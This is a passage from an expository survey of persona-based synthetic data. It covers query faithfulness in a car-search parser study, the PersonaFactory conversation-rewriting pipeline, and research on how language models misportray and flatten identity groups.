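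Parsers scored between 51.7 and 55.2 on the 156 freely written queries, compared with 79.6 to 83.2 on the description-based queries. Part of the difference may come from ambiguous queries, since annotators often disagreed about the settings. Closeness to the freely written queries also predicted accuracy on them less well, with a correlation of −0.500, though the sample is small.

Test results for other search systems can depend heavily on the choice of queries. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes a system whose real queries averaged 7 words, compared with 10 to 20 for synthetic ones. Expanding queries with a language model improved coverage by 32.9 points on one synthetic set but only 14.2 on real queries. In the university study in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, always returning the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on students' questions but 0.233 on synthetic ones, because students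 kept asking about the same few pages.

### A town that was not in the search

In one of the demographic prompts, the intent specified a Volvo XC40 but no location or price. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote "cheapest Volvo XC40 SUV 2018 or newer within 30 miles of Doncaster". The town and the interest in low prices came from the persona.

A parser trained on this pair learns to return no location for "within 30 miles of Doncaster" and to ignore "cheapest". On the live site, the same error could show a shopper in Doncaster expensive cars from the other end of the country. A check for realism or variety would not catch the error because the query is believable, so someone has to compare the query with the intent.

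Adding a persona can also make a generated query omit required details. *SynthTRIPs* (Banerjee, Satish and colleagues, 2025) combined 200 Persona Hub personas with travel filters, such as budget, month and interests, to generate requests for city trips. In one example, the persona was a trader who sells artisans' work around the world, and the filters specified nightlife in a little-visited city. Without the persona, the generator produced a request for little-known cities with bars, clubs and live music. With the persona and an example query in the prompt, it produced a request for cities with cultural heritage, historic centres and artisan markets, and left out nightlife.

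GPT-4o judged that Llama's queries expressed 75.9 per cent of the filters without a persona, 64.4 per cent with one, and 4.3 per cent with a persona and an example. Human experts were less strict but found the same order, rating 86.9, 80.6 and 34.6 per cent of queries as fully matching their filters. Personas roughly doubled the diversity score, from 0.101 to 0.221.

The modest drop from 75.9 to 64.4 per cent is the better estimate of how much a persona lowers the figure. The collapse came after the example was added, and no version included an example without a persona, so the example may be mostly responsible.

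### The 927 queries that every parser missed

To look for unfaithful queries more systematically, Ventirozos and colleagues ran all 30 trained parsers on 9,000 synthetic test queries, about 1,000 per prompt type. For 927 of these, no parser recovered the complete intent. Three language models then compared each of the 927 with its intent, and a majority labelled 345 (37.2 per cent) unfaithful.

The audit covers only queries that every parser got wrong, so this figure isn't the error rate of the synthetic data. Unfaithful queries are probably overrepresented among them, because a parser can't reliably recover a setting that the query leaves out. If all 345 labels were right and all the other queries in the pool were faithful, the error rate would be 3.8 per cent.

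The real rate could be lower because the models flagged too many queries. One researcher labelled 100 of the 927 queries and found 25 unfaithful, while the models had flagged 40. The rate could also be higher, because the audit misses errors that the parsers learned to reproduce. For example, if generators regularly left out the same setting, a parser could learn to add it anyway and pass the test.

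Comparisons between prompt types are more informative because they all used the same intents. Of roughly 1,000 queries per prompt type, the models flagged 23 with the plain prompt, 24 with personality and 24 with adjectives. They flagged 48 with demographics, 48 with syntax, and 52 with personality, adjectives and syntax combined. Personality prompts therefore improved the parser without an obvious loss of faithfulness, at least among the errors this audit could detect.

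Most of the flagged queries had lost a setting. Syntax prompts make this more likely because noun phrases and keyword strings drop small words that carry meaning. For example, "Ford Fiesta £8,000" doesn't specify whether the price is a minimum or a maximum. Dropping these words also makes the queries more like live traffic, where 83 per cent of queries contain none of them. But most live queries have no limit to express, so the synthetic queries resemble them partly because they have lost some of the intent. Even so, adding syntax raised F1 in all four comparisons, so the benefit seems to have outweighed the errors.

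A few queries reversed a setting, such as turning a minimum price of £500 into "under £500". Nearly all of these came from two of the open models, DeepSeek and Hunyuan, so a developer who changes generators would have to check faithfulness again.

### What applies to assistant prompts

The size of the gains probably doesn't carry over to general assistants. The study covers one British car website. Also, each field in a parser's output is either right or wrong, while a request for advice can have many good answers.

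The Doncaster error also has no direct equivalent in most SFT data. In Tülu 3 and PiKa, the answer comes after the request, so a town added because of the persona becomes part of the question and may be welcome variety. Faithfulness matters when part of the request is fixed beforehand, such as an existing answer or a constraint that a program will check. It also matters when a pipeline rewrites real conversations and must preserve what the users wanted, as in *PersonaFactory* (2026).

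The weak link between varied wording and usefulness also seems to hold in other settings. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, trained Llama-3-8B on 53 sets of 10,000 assistant conversations. Measures of vocabulary correlated only weakly with how well the resulting models did on open-ended requests. Of the measures of instructions in *From Macro to Micro* (2025), Self-BLEU correlated best with performance, at a moderate 0.42. *Less is Enough* (2026) reports that, in data for training toxic-text detectors, variety in single words correlated negatively with performance (−0.58), while coverage of task-relevant features correlated at 0.93.

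Simulated users of general assistants differ from real ones in some of the same ways that the synthetic car shoppers do. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave 24 simulators the goals of real WildChat users. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the closest to real behaviour, but on coding tasks its divergence from real users was 0.25, compared with 0.03 between two sets of real users. It failed to reproduce their terse messages and added greetings and thanks. These simulators had no personas, so the result doesn't show whether personas would narrow the gap.

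Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users and comparing them on tasks from real conversations. The assistant trained with persona-conditioned users, who might be told to be impatient, beat the original assistant on 61.3 per cent of tasks. The figure was 55.4 per cent after training with a plain role-playing model and 68.4 per cent after training with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages. Personas weren't measurably better than a simpler method in which the simulated conversation opens with a real user's first message.

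## PersonaFactory: rewriting conversations in a simulated user's voice

Suh and colleagues trained their assistants on whole conversations, so a model had to write every message on the human side. Developers can have a simulated user invent such a conversation turn by turn, or they can have a model rewrite the user's messages from an existing conversation in a persona's voice. In an invented conversation, the persona can affect both what the user wants and how the user writes, while rewriting should change only the writing style.

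### Letting the simulated user invent the conversation

The usual way to generate a synthetic conversation is to have one model play the user and another play the assistant. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron Personas* describes using this method for part of Nemotron 3 Super's training data. The model playing the user received a persona and a list of the assistant's tools. The prompts in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) repeat the persona and the situation at every user turn, so both can influence the whole conversation. They also include a reminder that this user tends to spread information over several turns.

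Models need such reminders because they are trained to act as assistants, not users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that prompting an assistant model to play a user works poorly, and that models trained on real users' messages do better.

*PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also prompts a model to play the user, but gives it information to withhold at first. A model reads a real user's request, infers what kind of person might have written it, then writes a task and several "memories", which are facts that the simulated user knows and the assistant doesn't. For example, a simulated finance manager working on an acquisition in Ireland has memories about a proposed tax structure, a comparison of taxes in Ireland, Singapore and Hong Kong, and the procedure for registering with the Irish tax authority. The simulated user reveals these in short messages that respond to what the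 assistant has just done.

The pipeline produced about 6,300 conversations with an average of 9.3 user turns. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on them raised its score from 76.2 to 80.3 on the project's own benchmark of 138 tasks. When Lv and colleagues sampled a persona first and had a model write a request for it, the same amount of data raised the score by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. The real request therefore seems to matter more than the persona.

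The benchmark favours this kind of training data, because its tasks also use a simulated user who reveals information gradually. A lighter form of fine-tuning on the same conversations raised the score on an independent benchmark of multi-turn tool use from 63.0 to 65.3.

### A profile with two layers

In PersonaForge, the generator still invents everything after the first request. Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, of EPFL and ETH Zurich, keep much more of the original conversation in *PersonaFactory* (November 2026). They argue that a one- or two-sentence persona changes what a simulated user talks about but hardly changes how the user types. Real users write in lowercase, leave out full stops, mix languages and make typos, while simulated users tend to write tidy standard English.

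PersonaFactory uses 743,010 profiles, each with two layers. The background layer gives age, gender, region, occupation, education, native language, hobbies, attitude to AI and skill with digital tools. The style layer describes how the person writes, with separate entries for capitalization, punctuation, emoji, abbreviations, typing errors, message structure and greetings, plus two to four personal quirks and an example message. Three open models wrote the profiles, and a fourth, MiniMax-M2.5, rejected about 5 per cent of them as incoherent or implausible.

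### Occupations without regions

In early trials, the generators produced a caricature of the world's labour force. The Swiss were mostly watchmakers and software engineers, and people in Eastern Europe and Asia were too often farmers. Doan and colleagues therefore took the choice away from the generators. A program now draws the occupation from a list of 575 and the region from a list of 599, independently of each other, and the generator has to build a person around the result. In symbols,

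p(occupation | region) = p(occupation)

so a profile from Switzerland is no more likely to be a watchmaker than a profile from Senegal.

This removes the stereotype along with real differences between countries. If 2 per cent of all profiles were farmers, about 2 per cent of each country's profiles would be farmers, although the true shares differ enormously. The collection therefore doesn't match any population, unlike personas built from census tables. This hardly matters for rewriting, because the occupation isn't meant to appear in the user's message.

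The style layer can also reintroduce stereotypes, because the generators still decide how someone types based on their age, education and native language. Their instructions rule out any quirk that would fit most people from the same region. Yet one profile, of a 66-year-old checkout operator in Zurich, lists the common Swiss greeting "Grüezi" as a quirk, along with smileys to soften requests. MiniMax-M2.5 flagged a more than trivial stereotype in only 0.2 per cent of profiles, though it may have missed some.

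Comparing the rewritten messages with those of real users gives a better idea of how accurate the styles are. Across 162 combinations of country and language, the rank correlation between the two was 0.48 for slang and 0.24 for starting in lowercase. For emoji it was −0.3, so groups that use more emoji in real messages tended to use fewer in the synthetic data. The positive correlations come from differences between languages, and the profiles did not reproduce differences between countries that share a language.

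### One conversation through the pipeline

PersonaFactory takes its conversations from WildChat and two model-written collections, UltraChat and an instruction-following set from NVIDIA. One UltraChat conversation begins with a question about how loved ones can support someone with empty nest syndrome, the sadness some parents feel when their children leave home.

The first stage chooses a persona. For a little over half of the released conversations, the pipeline searches for a persona who speaks the language of the request, preferably one with a link to its topic or to a place it mentions. Matching makes the rewriting easier. In a trial, the rewritten messages adopted the persona's style 72.5 per cent of the time with matched personas and 50.4 per cent with random ones who spoke the same language. Matching by topic may also mean that personas mostly ask about subjects close to their own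 background, such as mechanics asking about engines.

The pipeline assigns each remaining conversation a random persona and switches the conversation to that persona's language. It assigned the empty nest question to a 24-year-old woman in Geneva who works on fraud detection at a financial technology company. According to her profile, she writes in lowercase French with many abbreviations and some English technical terms.

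The next stage rewrites the user's message. If the language needs to change, a model first translates the message literally and then restyles the translation. The rewrite must make exactly the same request, use no more than two elements of the persona's style and leave out the persona's background. A program hides code, quotations, web addresses and numbers before the rewrite and restores them afterwards. If the rewrite is less than half as long as the original message, the pipeline keeps the original.

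In her version, the engineer asks the same question in casual French. She adds that the situation is really tough and that she doesn't want to mess it up, which makes a general question sound personal.

A model then writes a new answer to the new message. A hidden prompt gives it the engineer's profile so that it can adjust its tone, but the pipeline leaves this prompt out of the training data. An assistant trained on the conversation therefore has to learn to adjust its tone from the user's messages alone.

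The new answer must also fit the user's next message. In the original conversation, the user asks for activities to cheer up the loved one and then calls a weekend getaway a great idea, which makes sense only if the assistant has suggested one. A continuity check compares each new answer with the user's next message. If they don't fit, the answering model gets up to two attempts to revise the answer.

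This check may lead the pipeline to add bad answers on purpose. If the original user complained about a mistake, the complaint makes sense only when the new answer contains a mistake too, and the check's instructions include factual errors among the possible reasons for a user's reply. Original logs also contain bad answers, but a model fine-tuned on every assistant turn would learn to imitate the ones the pipeline adds as well.

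In her third message, the engineer asks for somewhere relaxing and jokes that she has had too much "API first" lately to want a tech trip. Nothing in the original conversation is about technology. The rewriting model based the joke on her job, which it should have left out.

Finally, a judge model screens the conversation for six kinds of failure, such as the wrong language, a broken format or an assistant that claims personal experience. About 79 per cent of 1.6 million conversations passed, including this one. Further filtering left 1,237,976 conversations in 85 languages. The screening misses some failures. In one released conversation with a laboratory technician, the assistant tells a story about a macaque and adds "don't ask how i know this".

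### What a profile needs to contain

Doan and colleagues tested whether the detailed profiles were necessary by rewriting 800 prompts with four forms of profile, keeping the personas, the rewriting model and the instructions the same. One form was a single sentence, like those in Persona Hub. Another followed SynthPAI, a 2024 dataset of simulated Reddit discussions whose profiles include a short description of writing style. MiniMax-M2.5 judged whether each rewrite adopted the persona's style and kept the original request.

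| Form of profile | Words | Style adopted (%) | Request kept (%) | Request kept when the language changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0 | 3.1 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Persona Hub | 13 | 5.5 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| SynthPAI | 83 | 43.5 | 98.0 | 94.0 |
| PersonaFactory | 280 | 69.2 | 96.1 | 89.2 |

The low score for Persona Hub's form is unsurprising, since the form contains no information about how the person writes. The comparison is still fair to Persona Hub, because only 1.4 per cent of its 200,000 released personas mention writing habits. The sentence nearly doubled the amount of text that the model changed, but it did not bring the result closer to the persona's style.

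This may also explain why Kambhatla and colleagues found little difference in wording between detailed and shortened personas. The details in a Persona Hub description mostly concern work and interests, and a model can't infer from "a PR manager" whether the person uses capital letters.

PersonaFactory's form does better than SynthPAI's mainly because it contains more information, not because it sorts that information into separate entries. When both forms contained the same facts at the same length, judges saw no difference in style. However, with Gemma-4-31B, the rewriting model in the main test, separate entries preserved the request about 5 percentage points more often. Real SynthPAI profiles, with style descriptions written by hand, did about as well as PersonaFactory's.

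The main drawback is in translated conversations, where the model preserved the original request 89.2 per cent of the time. In English it preserved the request 99.3 per cent of the time, almost the same as without a persona.

### When the request changes

These percentages come from a lenient test, which usually lets a rewrite pass if it adds something to the request. Doan and colleagues therefore also ran a stricter test, in which MiniMax-M2.5 compared every user message in the released corpus with its original. It labelled 74.0 per cent of the messages as making exactly the same request, 18.5 per cent as adding content, 4.1 per cent as missing content and 3.5 per cent as having a different scope. The core of the request survived in 97.2 per cent. The lenient test had passed 91.5 per cent of the messages that the stricter one flagged.

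In one original message, the user asks for examples of situations where people might have to make quick decisions. The version rewritten for a senior adviser on asylum policy in London asks about asylum cases instead and lists several, including a child who has a torn form and a flight leaving in two hours. This would be a fairly good synthetic prompt to generate from a persona, because it is specific and unlike most other requests, but it fails as a rewrite because the original user didn't ask about asylum.

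The strict label is only moderately reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 100 messages without seeing the model's labels, and their agreement on whether the request had changed was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's agreement was 0.60 with one researcher and 0.41 with the other. Both researchers disagreed with the model on nine messages, and the model was stricter on eight of them, so the true share of changed requests is probably a little lower than 26 per cent.

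Some changes are not caused by personas. On the 800 test prompts, Ministral-3-14B, the smaller of the two models that rewrote the corpus, added content to 8.9 per cent of messages even without a persona. Gemma-4-31B added content to none of the messages without a persona, and to 1.5 per cent when given only the background layer.

A changed request also does less harm here than in the car searches, because the answer is written after the request, as in Tülu 3 and PiKa. Training only on conversations whose requests all stayed the same made no measurable difference to the model.

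### Tidier than people, then more casual

Rewriting model-written conversations brings their capitalization and punctuation closer to those of real users, as intended. The share of messages beginning in lowercase rose from 0.5 to 43 per cent, compared with 27 per cent among real users. The share without final punctuation rose from 3 to 47 per cent, close to the 55 per cent among real users.

The results are less favourable when the original messages come from real people. Doan and colleagues measured variety in style as the average distance between embeddings of the messages, which represent how a text is written rather than its topic.

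| Source of the messages | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's instruction-following set | 0.274 | 0.744 |
| UltraChat | 0.567 | 0.801 |
| WildChat (real users) | 0.857 | 0.737 |

Rewriting made real users' styles less varied, probably because the text of many people was replaced with the limited range of styles that two models produce. WildChat, a dataset of real users' conversations, supplies 58 per cent of the released conversations, so for most of the corpus the benefit must come from something other than more varied style, such as the additional languages.

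The simulated users also use greetings, slang, emoji and repeated punctuation several times more often than real users do. Asked to judge which of two English messages looked more like something a real person had typed, MiniMax-M2.5 chose the rewrite 67.6 per cent of the time and the real message 17.6 per cent, with the rest draws. This shows that the judge mistakes casual typing for human typing, which makes model judgements of realism hard to trust.

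In a test on 646 prompts, limiting each message to two such markers raised the share that one judge considered natural from about 83 per cent to about 88, compared with 94 for real messages. The limit also lowered style adoption from about 64 per cent to between 53 and 58. Doan and colleagues recommend it, although they generated the released corpus without it.

A classifier trained to distinguish real WildChat messages from their persona-based rewrites was correct 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.9 per cent for paraphrases made without a persona and 50 per cent for guessing. The persona therefore made the text easier to recognize as synthetic, although it was meant to make the text more like a person's.

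People found it harder to tell rewrites from real messages. In a small study, AI experts judged 26 of 44 rewrites (59 per cent) and 29 of 41 real messages (71 per cent) to be human writing. Their overall accuracy was 55 per cent, but with so few judgements the true figure could be between about 45 and 65 per cent. The experts also gave the rewrites median ratings of 4 out of 5 for preserved meaning, style and plausibility.

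The study received only 11 sets of answers across nine languages, and seven of the languages had a single rater. The one Greek rater gave an average of 1.94 for style, partly because the Greek itself was garbled. The study also didn't compare PersonaFactory with plain translations or another persona method, so the ratings don't show that it improves on either.

### Training on four versions of the same conversations

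To test how the data affects an assistant, Doan and colleagues fine-tuned Apertus-v1.5-8B, an open Swiss model, on four versions of the same 79,817 conversations, none of which involved a change of language. The scores are averages over three training runs, and the length is the median length of an assistant's answer in the training data.

| User's messages | Assistant's answers | Answer length (characters) | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
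|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1,131 | 67.9 | 70.1 | 63.7 |
| Original | New, without a persona | 2,618 | 65.1 | 67.7 | 61.3 |
| Restyled | Original | 1,131 | 64.1 | 69.6 | 63.1 |
| Restyled | New, written for the persona | 956 | 69.7 | 67.0 | 64.4 |

Restyling only the user's messages lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by 3.8 points (95 per cent interval 0.9 to 6.7). The score probably fell because the old answers no longer fit the new requests. In one rewrite from the corpus, a question about cheap things to do in the Belgian city of Genk became a request that ruled out museums. If the original answer recommended a museum, the pair would teach the model to ignore an instruction. If a rewrite drops a requirement, the old answer still meets it, and the model learns to follow instructions that the user didn't give.

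Doan and colleagues didn't test this explanation. To do so, they could keep the original answers but train only on restyled messages whose request hadn't changed. If the score still fell, the cause would more likely be the mismatch in tone between a casual question and a formal answer.

The model trained on restyled messages, with answers written for them, did about as well as the model trained on the original data. It scored 1.8 points higher on IFEval, which could be chance, and 3.1 points lower on grade-school maths (GSM8K). On real WildChat requests, two outside judge models chose its answers over the other model's in 54.6 to 57.5 per cent of cases, after a correction for length.

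It did not get better at handling messy input. Typos, missing punctuation and lowercase text lowered the scores of all four models by similar amounts, which is disappointing because the method is meant to make training messages look more like real typing.

The complete version also beat the one with original messages and new answers by 4.6 points on IFEval (interval 1.1 to 8.2). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulated users, because the model that wrote the answers was also given the hidden persona, and its answers were much shorter. To separate the two effects, Doan and colleagues would need a fifth version with restyled messages and new answers written without the persona.

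The largest gain, which came from conversations that changed language, has the same problem. Training on persona-styled conversations gave a score of 67.0 on a multilingual test of instruction following, compared with 59.7 for plain translations and new answers. This comes from a single training run, and the model again gave much shorter answers to real requests.

The clearest effect of training on the rewritten conversations was that the assistant adapted more to the way people write. When 12 simulated users each made the same 300 requests, the correlation between the formality of a message and its answer was 0.378 after training on the original conversations and 0.463 after training on the rewritten ones. For emoji, the correlation rose from 0.125 to 0.392.

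Many users may like this, but it could also teach the assistant mistaken assumptions about a group. The hidden prompt told the answering model to avoid heavy jargon if a persona's education suggested it would be unfamiliar. An assistant trained on the results sees only the user's messages, not the persona, so it might learn to give simpler answers to anyone who writes casually, including a specialist in a hurry. The answers were about as similar in meaning to the answer for the unstyled request as they were with the original training data (0.826 and 0.829), but embedding similarity could easily miss a technical detail that the assistant left out.

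## Simulated identity groups compared with real people

The developers of PersonaFactory compared how simulated and real users type. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray*, asked 3,200 people in the United States about their experiences and opinions to test whether simulated members of their social groups shared them. They found that models often misportrayed groups, simulating them as outsiders imagine them instead of as members describe themselves. The models also flattened groups, making members seem more alike than they are.

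The final version of the study came out in 2025, but the four models it tested date from 2023. Researchers have since tested newer models with related methods, and their results conflict on some points.

### Members, outsiders and models

Wang and colleagues chose 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they thought a member would. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, which was trained on data without refusals or moralizing. They were told to speak from the perspective of someone with a given identity, such as a Black woman living in America, and gave 100 answers for each.

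One question was about what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two more were about the political topics on which survey answers depended most on the identity in question, such as healthcare and criminal justice for race. There were also two annotation tasks: explaining whether messages were toxic and rewriting gloomy messages positively.

People and models answered in free text, and Wang and colleagues removed phrases such as "as a woman" before comparing the answers in six ways. Two measures compare words, two compare embeddings, and two compare where the answers fall on a five-point scale, such as one for how hard life seems to be for the group. For each model answer, one of the embedding measures finds the closest answer from a group member and the closest from an outsider. If the outsiders' answers are significantly closer on average, the result counts as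 misportrayal.

On the question about life in America, each persona had 24 comparisons (four models on six measures). The models were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of these for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On the two political questions, each persona had 48 comparisons, and the models were significantly closer to outsiders in 32 for a non-binary person, 27 each for a person with impaired vision and a member of Generation Z, 26 for a woman and 15 for a White person. The annotation tasks did not show this pattern, because identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

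In one example, GPT-4 produced an answer about immigration in the voice of a person with impaired vision, who can't fully see pictures of crowds at the border and relies on sounds and descriptions instead. Few people with impaired vision would probably mention their eyesight when discussing immigration policy, though an outsider might well guess that it shapes their views.

The counts are less conclusive than they look. The six measures use the same answers, so the 23 findings out of 24 are far from independent. Members and outsiders also gave fairly similar answers in many cases, so a model can be closer to the outsiders by only a small margin. The study supports the claim that models misportray some groups on some questions, with the strongest evidence for non-binary people and people with impaired vision.

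An outsider's view may also be the best a developer can get. People predict the judgements of their own group better than those of another group, and *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports that this was especially true of women predicting men's judgements. The error of the open model GPT-OSS-120B differed much less between men's and women's judgements. But men and women know a great deal about each other, so the result may not extend to small groups that outsiders seldom meet.

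### Variation within groups

The evidence for flattening is more consistent. On every question Wang and colleagues compared, all four models gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly all identities and on nearly all of the four measures of variety. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the scale. The scoring could explain part of that gap, since people placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. But the models' answers were also less varied on the measures based on the text itself.

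The models often described being non-binary as a constant struggle with people who ignore one's pronouns. The non-binary participants gave more complicated accounts. One identified as transmasculine and used both "he" and "they" pronouns.

Flattening doesn't necessarily make the groups more alike. If X is an answer on a numerical scale and G is the group of the person who gave it, the law of total variance states that

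Var(X) = E[Var(X|G)] + Var(E[X|G])

The first term on the right is the average variance within the groups, and the second is the variance between the groups' averages. In the following invented example, two groups of four people answer a question on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Group A | Group B | Within | Between | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4, 4, 8, 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
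| Simulated, difference kept | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 7, 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Simulated, difference doubled | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 8, 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Simulated, difference lost | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three simulations cut the variance within groups from 4 to 1. When the difference between groups is kept, the group averages are still 4 and 6, so comparing averages would not reveal the flattening. When the difference is doubled, the eight answers taken together are exactly the ones the real people gave, so measuring the dataset's overall variety would not reveal it either. But in that simulation everyone in group B gives a higher answer than everyone in group A, while two real members of A gave higher answers than two real members of B.

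In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured a similar split with newer models. They built 14,000 personas, each from one real respondent to the European Social Survey. Each persona listed the respondent's country, nine facts such as age and education, and the importance of 21 personal values to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions that the respondent had also answered. Suchecki and Florès used a regression to estimate how much of the variance in the answers the personas could explain. In the table, variances are scaled so that the variance of people's answers is 1.

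| Answers from | Explained by persona | Remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The personas affected the models' answers far more than the same characteristics affected people's, and answers within a profile varied much less for the models than for people. On the question of whether obedience is among the most important values for children to learn, the personas explained more variance in each model's answers than the total variance among people.

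Some of the 0.808 is error, because people misread questions or answer differently from day to day. But the gap remained when Suchecki and Florès assumed that as little as half of the variance in human answers was reliable. Gemini's remaining variance of 0.255 may also be too high. Gemini ran at temperature 0 and should give nearly the same answer to the same persona every time, so most of that variance probably comes from persona effects that the regression missed.

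Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't restore the missing variation. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variation between runs was 12 per cent as large as the remaining variance among people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found similarly little variation on a question that allowed two choices. Two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real respondents.

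More detailed personas may not fix this, because a model can rely on whichever detail is closest to the question. When GPT-5-mini was asked whether the government should reduce income differences, the persona's attitude to equal treatment accounted for 67.0 per cent of the variation in answers that the persona explained. For people, the share was 14.1 per cent, and their country was a better predictor. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with "digital twins", simulations of particular individuals, on 164 outcomes. Even with rich data about each person, the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2.

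### Differences between groups

Studies disagree about whether models exaggerate the differences between groups. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate these differences and make some opinions look nearly universal. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) adds that digital twins were especially error-prone for Black adults and Republicans.

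Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), aiming group led by a different Wang, found the opposite in *Necessary for What?*. They gave 11 open models the profiles of real respondents to two US surveys, along with eight of each person's earlier answers. In the median model, differences between groups were about a fifth as large as in reality. They also call this flattening, but they mean reduced variance between groups, as in the last row of the invented example.

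The models did much better on people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, than on their attitudes. The median model reproduced 76 per cent of the group differences in circumstances and 22 per cent of those in attitudes. Some differences in attitudes were also reversed. Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but in seven of the models atheists were more likely to say so.

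The missing differences were mostly predictable from the information in the prompts. A simple statistical model given the same information recovered 74 per cent of the typical difference in one survey and 55 per cent in the other. However, it had an advantage because it learned from other people's answers to the same questions.

Wang, Shan and Ku also gave the models each respondent's answers paired with someone else's profile. Real people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own investments outside a retirement account. In the median model's predictions, the difference was 51 points when grouped by the income in the prompt and 2 points when grouped by the respondents' real incomes. The model relied on the income in the prompt and made little use of the respondent's answers.

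Studies may disagree about group differences partly because they examine different ones. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) measured what share of a group would have to change their answers for the group to match the whole population. For gender, the average was 3.9 per cent among real Americans and 7.4 per cent in GPT-4o-mini's simulations. For race it was 8.0 per cent in both, and for religion it was 8.8 and 9.3 per cent. The model exaggerated the gender difference, which was small among real people, but roughly preserved the larger differences for race and religion.

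Wang, Shan and Ku measured shrinkage only where the real groups differed by at least 5 points, so their figure of one fifth excludes any difference a model produced where people had almost none. This choice makes shrinkage look more common, but it doesn't explain the reversed attitudes or why the results for religion were so much worse in their study than in the other one.

Models also have trouble simulating people with combined identities. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared the errors models make when simulating Black Republicans, for example, with the errors they make when simulating Black people and Republicans separately. If a model used both identities, its errors for the combination should resemble the sum of its errors for each. In 75 to 82 per cent of cases across eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the errors were closer to those for one identity alone.

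These percentages need a baseline, because one identity can match better than the sum of two by chance. In a calibration for GPT-4o-mini, one identity matched better 40 per cent of the time when the errors were a sum, and 84 per cent of the time when only one identity mattered. The model's actual result was 78 per cent, so it mostly used one identity. Real subgroups, by contrast, were close to a sum of their two identities. The models most often dropped race and religion, which had the strongest effects on real opinions.

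### Possible causes in the training

Wang and colleagues argue that models misportray identity groups because web text seldom reveals its author's identity. A blind woman who writes about car insurance probably doesn't mention that she is blind. Where the words "a blind person" appear, the author may well be sighted. A prompt with those words therefore leads the model towards text about blind people, much of it written by sighted people.

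This could also explain why the effect was strongest for certain groups. Outsiders often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. White people seldom mention their own race because they tend to treat it as the norm, so a text that calls someone White is more likely to have been written by someone else. This explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues did not examine training data to confirm it.

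They attribute flattening to the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, because it rewards likely text. This is less convincing. For true probabilities p and model probabilities q, the usual loss is

L = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

and it is lowest when q equals p. If 70 per cent of a group's texts express one view and 30 per cent another, a model that always expresses the first view has a higher loss than one that keeps the 70–30 split. A model trained perfectly on this loss would not flatten anything that its data and prompt distinguish.

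The later training that turns a model into an assistant is a more likely cause, since it can make typical answers more probable. Wang and colleagues suspect that it made the GPT models' answers especially flat. Wizard Vicuna, which was trained without the usual safety data, also gave flat answers, but it is still an assistant model. Asking a base model and its assistant version the same questions would help separate the two causes.

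Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models would have the same faults if developers kept training them the same way. The 2026 surveys support the prediction for variation within groups. But they didn't include outsiders imitating group members, so they don't show whether current models still resemble outsiders more than members.

### Measuring caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposes a test for caricature that needs only the model's own output, which is useful when a developer generates too many texts to recruit people for comparison with each one. It defines a caricature as a simulation that sets a persona apart from others and exaggerates its distinguishing features, to the detriment of the topic.

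The first part of the test is individuation. The model writes 100 texts on a topic as the persona and 100 as just "a person". A classifier learns from 80 per cent of these texts to tell the two sets apart by their embeddings. Individuation is the classifier's accuracy on the other 20 per cent, where guessing would score 0.5. Groups can have different views on a topic, so a high score isn't a fault in itself.

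The second part, exaggeration, measures whether the difference comes from the persona's stock features. The model writes one set of texts as the persona with no topic, and another on the topic with no particular persona. Cheng and colleagues find the words that distinguish the two sets, average the embeddings of each group of words, and subtract the topic average from the persona average. The result is a direction V that runs from the topic towards the persona. With c as the average cosine similarity between a set of texts and V,

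exaggeration = (c(simulation) − c(topic only)) / (c(persona only) − c(topic only))

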